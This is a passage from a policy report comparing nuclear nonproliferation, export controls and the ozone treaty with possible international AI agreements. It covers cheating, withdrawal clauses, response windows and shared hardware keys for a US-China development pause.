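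In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty. They matched members with nonmembers that were similar on this estimate and on other variables, then ran a regression on the matched sample. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for nonmembers and 1.14 percent for members.

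The matching works only if the variables capture what governments want, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that any differences the variables miss would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The data are also thin. Historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and recoding a few cases can change the findings of such studies. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical one so far but doubts that anyone can isolate the treaty's effect. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say by how much.

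### Pressure on allies

The historian Francis Gavin credits American strategy more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan support this view. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee's government began secret nuclear weapons work and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 while this work continued. American officials threatened to withhold financing for a nuclear power station and warned that the alliance was at risk, and South Korea cancelled the French purchase in January 1976.

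Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test. It ratified the NPT in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations, but it kept working on plutonium until the United States made it stop in 1977. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. The United States then used his evidence that the work had resumed to make Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

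American pressure, rather than NPT membership, stopped both governments from seeking a bomb. It worked because both depended on the United States for their defence and nuclear supplies. But the treaty made the pressure easier to apply, because Washington could demand that they keep a promise they had already made, and inspectors had a right to visit their declared plants.

This leverage failed where the United States needed the other country's help more. In *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, which borders Pakistan.

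The superpowers could also act together against a country that was close to neither. According to NTI, an American nonproliferation group, they cooperated in the late 1970s to prevent a South African nuclear test, even though they were backing opposite sides in the Horn of Africa. South Africa still built six nuclear weapons in secret. No such partnership exists for AI. American and Chinese companies compete to supply the rest of the world, and a country that one side refuses to supply can turn to the other.

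### What suppliers could hold back

India's nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on export guidelines and write them into their own laws. A separate "trigger list", also from 1974, names items that a country may buy only if it accepts IAEA safeguards. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the group added a list of dual-use goods, such as high-strength metals and precision machine tools.

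The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are voluntary, and its members have made exceptions for important customers. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, they exempted India from the requirement to put all its nuclear plants under safeguards, although they had formed the group in response to India's nuclear test.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found ways around these controls. While working for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s, he copied centrifuge designs, and Pakistan then bought parts from European companies, often choosing items just outside the lists. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A workshop in Malaysia made parts for Libya, and middlemen in Dubai shipped them. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment on its way to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later.

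Iran based its first centrifuges on Khan's designs. Libya bought plans and thousands of parts from his network over several years but never had a working enrichment plant. Robichaud's view that the controls held up surprisingly well against the network is too generous given what Pakistan and Iran achieved, but Libya's failure shows that a country with a stolen design still faced years of difficult engineering.

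### Embargoes against a rival

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep weapons, advanced machinery and computers from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union had no reason to cooperate, and CoCom's own members wanted the trade. At the same March 1963 conference, a reporter told Kennedy that trade between America's main European allies and the Soviet Union had reportedly quadrupled in eight years. Kennedy then admitted that there was "pressure always to dilute this list" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

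In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet navy machine tools and controls for shaping quieter submarine propellers. The companies lied about the machines to get export licences, and Western governments learned of the sale only years later. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the Western export-control group CoCom, includes Russia and makes decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists.

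American chip controls resemble CoCom more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because they are aimed at the main rival. The rules have changed often.

| Date | Change in American controls |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to sell China the best AI chips and the tools for making them |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, which caught the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
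| January 2025 | A worldwide system of quotas, withdrawn in May before it took effect |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power |
| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres abroad |

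These reversals make it hard to measure what any single rule achieved. They also weaken the threat behind the rules, because a buyer who expects Washington to relax a rule can wait.

Smugglers brought banned chips into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for four of the 32,000-chip training runs in the earlier example. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabeling them with the name of an invented company.

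Chinese firms also make their own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei lacked the best chipmaking machines and did not have enough high-bandwidth memory. Chinese output has probably grown since then, and Beijing has supported domestic production by discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20. The controls gave China another reason to replace American chips, though it had been trying to do so well before 2022.

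The controls have clearly limited China's compute. By Epoch AI's count, China has only about 6 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. The controls may have kept China from catching up, but it has still built very capable models.

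### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can run, copy or modify an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights. Most leading Chinese laboratories release many of their models this way, and the American government encouraged the practice in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The United States and China are thus helping to spread models only somewhat weaker than their best, whereas in the 1960s both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

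In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. This gap is shorter than the average Chinese lag, partly because the estimate also counts open models from American and European companies. In another analysis that year, Epoch AI found that a model small enough to run on one high-end gaming processor could match the best models of six to 12 months earlier. Both estimates are more than a year old, and they rely on benchmarks, which may miss abilities that matter for an attack.

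Copying and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a copy of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. A single server with eight H200 chips has enough memory to run it. The training run in the earlier example used 32,000 chips, or 4,000 times as many. Inspectors who could reliably find every cluster of 1,000 chips would detect the training but have almost no chance of finding the copies.

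Someone who downloads a model has the finished product, whereas Khan's customers received drawings and parts and still had to build thousands of centrifuges. Chip shortages would still limit how many copies of the model a group could run at once. That might hinder an attack that needed thousands of agents, but it would do little against someone who needed only one copy to help design a pathogen.

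A control that only delays the spread of a technology may still be worthwhile. American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan lasted long enough for both to become democracies whose leaders had less interest in the bomb. In AI the delay is much shorter, but defenders can use it. If a restricted model can find serious software flaws seven months before an open one can, companies have seven months to repair them.

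### Trade, money and substitutes

Nuclear suppliers mostly relied on refusing exports. The Montreal Protocol also gave countries reasons to join its phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans.

Members had to stop importing these chemicals from nonmembers within a year of the treaty taking effect, and they later restricted exports to nonmembers and trade in finished products. A country that stayed out risked losing customers for its refrigerators and electronics. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay their extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

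The effect of these two inducements depends on how many countries have already joined. Let b be what a country would gain by staying out and continuing the banned work, F the help it would receive from the fund, and T the trade it would lose if every other country were a member. If members account for a share m of world trade, the country does better by joining when

F + mT > b.

Suppose that b is 10 and T is 12. Without a fund, a country joins only once members have more than 83 percent of world trade. A fund worth 3 lowers that threshold to 58 percent. Each new member raises m, the members' share of world trade, so a fund that persuades the first reluctant countries to join can bring in others without paying them.

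The ozone treaty had two advantages that trade rules could not have created. First, chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable cost, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Second, limiting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limits would cost the country about $21 billion and, even if it acted alone, bring more than $1.3 trillion in benefits by preventing skin cancers and other harm. AI might resemble this case if governments came to believe that an unsafe model endangered its own developer even when no one else built one.

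A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but AI has no comparable substitute. A country that accepts a limit on the most capable models gives up some of what makes AI valuable. Narrow systems for medicine or weather forecasting could replace some of the lost benefits, though probably not in fields where customers pay for general ability.

### What an AI regime could offer

Members could offer outsiders remote access to advanced models without giving them the weights. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its first low-enriched uranium in 2019, is a nuclear precedent. A country that loses its normal supplier for political reasons can buy reactor fuel there, so it has less need to enrich uranium itself. An AI version would need data centres in several countries and a rule that no single government could cut off a member that was keeping the agreement. Without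 that rule, a cautious government would build its own models in case it lost access.

Supervised chips are another possible inducement. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations while seeking American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The deal shows that access to American technology can change a company's behaviour, but it drew G42 away from China without limiting the models G42 could build.

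Of the inducements used to prevent nuclear proliferation, the security guarantee is the hardest to copy for AI. Alliances with the United States made nuclear weapons less necessary for West Germany and Japan. Members of an AI agreement could promise to share tools for finding software flaws and to help one another recover from attacks. This would reduce the fear of falling behind, but it would not replace the income a country expects from its own AI industry.

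All of these offers have to compete with open-weight models, which are free and require no inspections. In the formula, m and T would both be small if China stayed outside an American agreement and kept publishing its models, and a fund would have to pay for nearly everything. If both countries joined and stopped publishing their most dangerous models, other countries would have much more to lose by staying out. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says that superpower cooperation underpinned the nuclear regime and that competition is now eroding it. An AI regime would probably need that cooperation even more, since either country can supply the whole world with models at almost no cost.

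### When members feel cheated

Members of the NPT still argue about whether the nuclear powers have kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far fewer than at the end of the Cold War, but China is building more, and Perry World House reports that President Emmanuel Macron announced plans in March 2026 to enlarge France's arsenal.

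Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met in New York in April and May 2026 for the treaty's review conference, held about every five years. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withdrew an eight-page draft because he saw no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. Negotiators had already removed a call for talks on a successor to New START and any mention of North Korea's weapons.

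Observers disagree about why the 2026 NPT Review Conference ended without a final document and how much that matters. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional dispute and thinks such conferences should not focus on regional issues. Jiji Press (2026), in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, attributes the failure to differences over disarmament. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", while Russia's foreign ministry said it was no tragedy, according to RIA Novosti. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 conference*, still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

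Consensus documents are a poor measure of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty works, because one country can block them. Members last agreed on one in 2010, and no country has left the treaty since. The dispute over Iran is more worrying, because other countries may take a warning from the fact that Iran accepted safeguards and was then bombed. An AI agreement that promised members access and protection would lose support in the same way if the leading countries kept building more capable models for themselves and attacked a member's data centres on suspicion.

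### Testing the offer

An AI access programme could avoid the selection problem in studies of the NPT by choosing its members by lottery. If 40 countries applied for 20 places in the first three years, the countries admitted and those turned away would differ only by chance. Researchers could then compare how many countries in each group built large training clusters of their own.

If ten of the 20 countries left out built such clusters and only two of those admitted did, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. That would be good evidence that access reduces demand for independent development. Similar numbers in both groups would suggest that members were taking the benefits without changing their plans. The organisers would learn nothing from the lottery about countries that never applied, which may include the most dangerous ones.

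For models that spread by copying, researchers should measure what defenders do with the delay that controls create. When a restricted model finds software flaws, researchers could count how many the software's owners repair before an open-weight model can find the same flaws. If owners repaired nearly all of them, controls that delayed the open-weight model by a few months would be justified. If most flaws remained open, governments would have to stop the model's release, and chip controls can't do that once the developer has trained it.

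## Can an agreement survive cheating and withdrawal?

A country can accept money, inspectors and access to advanced models and still cheat later, or simply leave. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what governments would do once they had caught a violator, in an essay titled "After Detection—What?". He thought a government planning to cheat would worry less about discovery than about what the other side would do next. Discovery helps only if it leaves enough time to act:

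time to detect + time to respond < time to complete the breakout.

Inspectors caught both North Korea and Iran breaking their safeguards obligations. North Korea built a bomb anyway, and by 2023 Iran could have made the material for one in less than two weeks.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took swabs from its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and laboratories found plutonium traces from several batches made over several years. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to see two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended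 the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor, which destroyed much of the evidence of its past plutonium production. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. That October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and the construction of two larger reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors less suited to making weapons material. North Korea would not have to account for its earlier plutonium until work on the first of the promised reactors was well advanced.

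The freeze lasted eight years and prevented a great deal of plutonium production. By American estimates, the larger reactors could have made enough for about 30 bombs a year. But the freeze left the fuel rods at Yongbyon, close to the plant that could extract their plutonium. Oil deliveries often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing the first one. Meanwhile, North Korea was buying enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan's network.

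American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced it would leave the NPT the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Finke reports that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and that many NPT members still don't accept the withdrawal as valid. North Korea extracted about 25 kilograms of plutonium from the stored rods, roughly three significant quantities, and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

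The response to North Korea failed even though other governments had 14 years to act after the first discrepancy and almost 45 months after the withdrawal. The IAEA reported North Korea to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council passed no resolution on North Korea until July 2006. The United States was about to invade Iraq, and an attack on North Korea would still have put Seoul at risk. Stopping the oil had also removed much of what North Korea stood to lose by leaving. Critics of the Bush administration think a more patient response in 2002 could have kept the plutonium frozen, while its defenders reply that North Korea had already broken the deal.

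### Iran and the one-year margin

The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran tried to guarantee enough time for a response. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and wanted to extend this to at least a year.

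Breakout time depends on the number of centrifuges and on how much enriched uranium a country already has. By the standard formula, producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of separation work. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each did slightly less than one unit a year. The agreement cut the number enriching uranium to 5,060, which would have needed a little over a year to produce that amount. It also capped the stockpile at about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, which contains only 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235 and would have shortened breakout time by about two months. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, whereas North Korea had kept its fuel rods beside the reprocessing plant.

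The agreement also set the response in advance. If any other party complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop sanctions from returning. If inspectors noticed a rush to build a bomb within a month and sanctions returned a month later, about ten months would remain for pressure or force to work.

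In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration argued that the agreement did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. The IAEA confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, but from 2019, as American sanctions tightened, Iran exceeded one limit after another. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which takes more than 95 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

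Inspectors reported these steps as they happened, so detection was not the main problem. The United States had already reimposed its strongest sanctions while Iran was complying, and therefore had little left to threaten except force. In September 2025, after the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants, Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions through a procedure that Russia and China could not veto. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and the procedure had no means of making them enforce them.

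The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. Its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report the breach to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry blames any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks may explain the present lack of access, but the board's original finding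 came before them and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites.

### The right to leave

Iran may now leave the NPT. Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains that the member must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. It must also state its reasons, but nobody else has to approve them.

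Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports the lawmakers' argument that accepting "maximum supervision" brought Iran no security and helped its enemies find targets. The foreign ministry said on 23 November 2026 that Iran had made no decision, according to the Russian state outlet RT. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat quoted by Tabnak, warns that leaving the treaty and deciding to build a bomb could expose Iran to attack before it had a credible deterrent. This danger may restrain Iran more than the treaty's notice period does.

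Governments demand withdrawal clauses because they cannot foresee what they will have to give up under a treaty. Finke expects this concern to be stronger for AI, because governments' views of its risks and benefits will probably change faster than in other fields. Without a legal way to withdraw, a government that changed its mind would be more likely to cheat, and some governments would never sign. Even if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal if all parties agree and, in narrow cases, after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks it might count as such a change if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

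A withdrawal clause can also provide a legal route to breakout. A member can build enrichment plants under safeguards, give notice, and use them for weapons after three months. The danger depends mostly on what the treaty let it build. If a country obeys the rules until its notice expires, the others have 15 months from the announcement if its breakout time is one year, but less than three and a half months if it is 12 days. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged suppliers to require the return of nuclear equipment after a withdrawal. An AI agreement could attach a similar condition to chips, though a government that planned to leave would be unlikely to return them.

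Finke compared how eight sets of international agreements end. The table below shows the rules for a single member leaving. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a 2017 ban that no nuclear-armed country has joined.

| Agreement | Notice a party must give | Who has withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan |
| NPT | Three months | North Korea, though many members dispute it |
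| ABM Treaty | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Nobody |
| START I | Six months | Nobody |
| New START | Three months | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | One year, and no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year, after an initial three years | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after an initial four years | Nobody |

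The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six that Finke gives. None of these agreements included criteria for deciding when it had served its purpose and could end for everyone. Some had expiry dates, and the rest mainly covered early withdrawal by one party. This gap matters more for AI because most proposals are for a temporary limit. If the parties have not agreed on what would make further development safe, each can claim that it is safe whenever it wants the limit to end.

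Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members should be able to leave within that time if they need to stay ahead. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in an earlier study of 86 international agreements. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

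The scenario shows why a four-month notice period might suit a member threatened by an outsider, but it is less useful for judging whether that period would protect members from one another. A departing rival could spend the four months preparing its data centres and then start training on the first permitted day. The other side could give notice at the same time, so open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating. But both would then be preparing to race, and the agreement would probably be over before either notice expired.

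### How the response window shrinks

In Gan's model of an American and Chinese pause, a secret project that starts later takes less time to catch up, because chip stocks keep growing. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time begins at 12 months, twice its lag, because 81 percent of its progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes.

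How long the pause can last depends on two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. Gan sets each country's payoff at 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would discover a violation, in discoveries per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that a violation goes unnoticed throughout the window is e^(−mw). If the other side discovers it in time, both countries end up racing. Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

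2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

The second condition is that each country must gain at least as much from a pause as it loses to monitoring. It gains 1.5 compared with a race and loses 27m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, which means one discovery every 18 months on average. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

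| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to discovery needed to deter cheating (months) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for enough inspection. A fixed detection standard would fail even earlier. An inspectorate that needs ten months to find a violation is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12, when the window is 8.61 months.

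Deterrence in this model is also limited, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Holding that figure to 10 percent would require m to be ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either government would accept. The agreement therefore relies on each government weighing the odds as the model assumes, and it would offer little protection against a leader who was reckless or misjudged them.

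Gan varies several of these illustrative assumptions, and some move the date a great deal.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |
| The leader needs one month to restart development | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
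| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower's time to answer the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| AI progress without a pause takes twice as long | 19.1 |

The price of monitoring and the growth of compute have the largest effects. With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying at 31.8 months, because a cheater could no longer catch up before the planned pause ends at 36 months. The figure therefore does not show when inspection would fail.

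Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped, and this assumption matters as much as any number in the table. In the same simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader is still first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6, because it does research much faster. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The model therefore fits a world in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

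The model leaves out false alarms, private doubts about the evidence, and the secrets that inspectors might learn. Governments in the model cannot build more chips in response to the agreement or renegotiate it as circumstances change. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, while false findings could make it harder. The model also leaves out third countries, which might have time to catch up during a pause of two or three years.

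### Sanctions, a restart and shared keys

Governments could answer a violation by imposing sanctions, resuming their own development, or shutting down the violator's chips. They could also attack its data centres, as they might under MAIM. To deter cheating, the measure they choose has to take effect within the response window, and a potential violator has to believe they would use it.

Sanctions are slow. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran in December 2006, and the agreement limiting its nuclear programme came almost nine years later. North Korea has been under sanctions since 2006 and has tested five more bombs. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could not punish either. An AI treaty could copy the Iran agreement's automatic return of sanctions. Other members would cut off chips and trade after 30 days unless a majority voted to wait. A chip embargo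 would still leave the violator with the chips it already had. In a related simulation, Gan roughly approximates such restrictions by halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which adds only 1.3 months to the 12 the follower needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas adds 2.9 months, so better security at the leader's laboratories might help more than an embargo.

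The leader can restart development without anyone else's approval, and this is the only response to cheating in Gan's model. The leader has to keep enough researchers and equipment ready to restart quickly, because each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. That readiness could look to the other side like preparation for a breakout. The threat to restart also becomes less believable as the danger of AI increases. Gan's main example assumes that a race ends in catastrophe 40 percent of the time, and a leader that catches a cheater prefers racing, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. At the 80 percent risk from the underlying simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting, so the threat doesn't deter the follower. The threat starts to work only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. With a much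 lower risk, the threat is believable at once, but the pause is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

A treaty that depended on this threat would therefore work best at moderate levels of danger. Governments that thought a race would probably kill everyone would have the strongest reason to agree but the weakest threat to enforce the agreement. They would need a response that did not involve racing.

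Shared control of hardware might give each party a quick way to respond to cheating. Finke mentions proposals in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can stop the others' development by withholding its key. For example, each chip might need a new digital permit every week, signed by both the American and Chinese governments. If China found a violation, it could refuse to sign, and the American chips would stop within days. Neither government would have to win a vote, build anything or start a race. The method would work only on declared chips with security features that a government could not remove, so a secret data centre full of older chips would keep running. Chips with such features are probably still years away.

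The keys would also give each country a way to damage the other's economy. A government might withhold its signature during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, or because of a false alarm. If the chance of this were 1 percent each week, the chance of a shutdown within a year would be 41 percent (1 − 0.99⁵²). The parties could reduce this danger by giving a third key to a neutral body and requiring any two of the three. Neither rival alone could then stop the other, but the neutral body would have to decide quickly whose evidence to believe. The parties could also limit the keys to large training clusters, so that hospitals and businesses would keep the AI they already use during a shutdown.

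### Rehearsing a violation

Before signing an agreement, governments could test how fast they can respond to a violation. Organisers would plant evidence of one at a cooperating data centre without telling the inspectors or officials when. They would then record how long inspectors took to find it, how long officials took to accept it, and how long engineers took to restart a suspended project. If these steps took three months, two months and one month, the six-month total would be within Gan's response window at month 18 but not at month 24. The IAEA board took 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in breach, which would be too slow even on the first day.

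The 12-month catch-up time also needs evidence, because Gan takes it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. Researchers could measure it by giving several teams a frozen model's test scores as a target, limiting them to a follower's share of compute, and denying them any newer work from the leaders. If the teams needed a year or more, governments would have time for a slow, careful response. If they needed four months, even a restart would often come too late, and a pause would need limits on chip production or shared keys from the beginning.

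To test the keys, engineers could withdraw permission from a cluster while a well-funded team tried to keep it running. A shutdown that held for a year would give governments time to negotiate with a violator or impose other penalties. If the team restored the cluster in a few weeks, the keys would provide little more than a warning.
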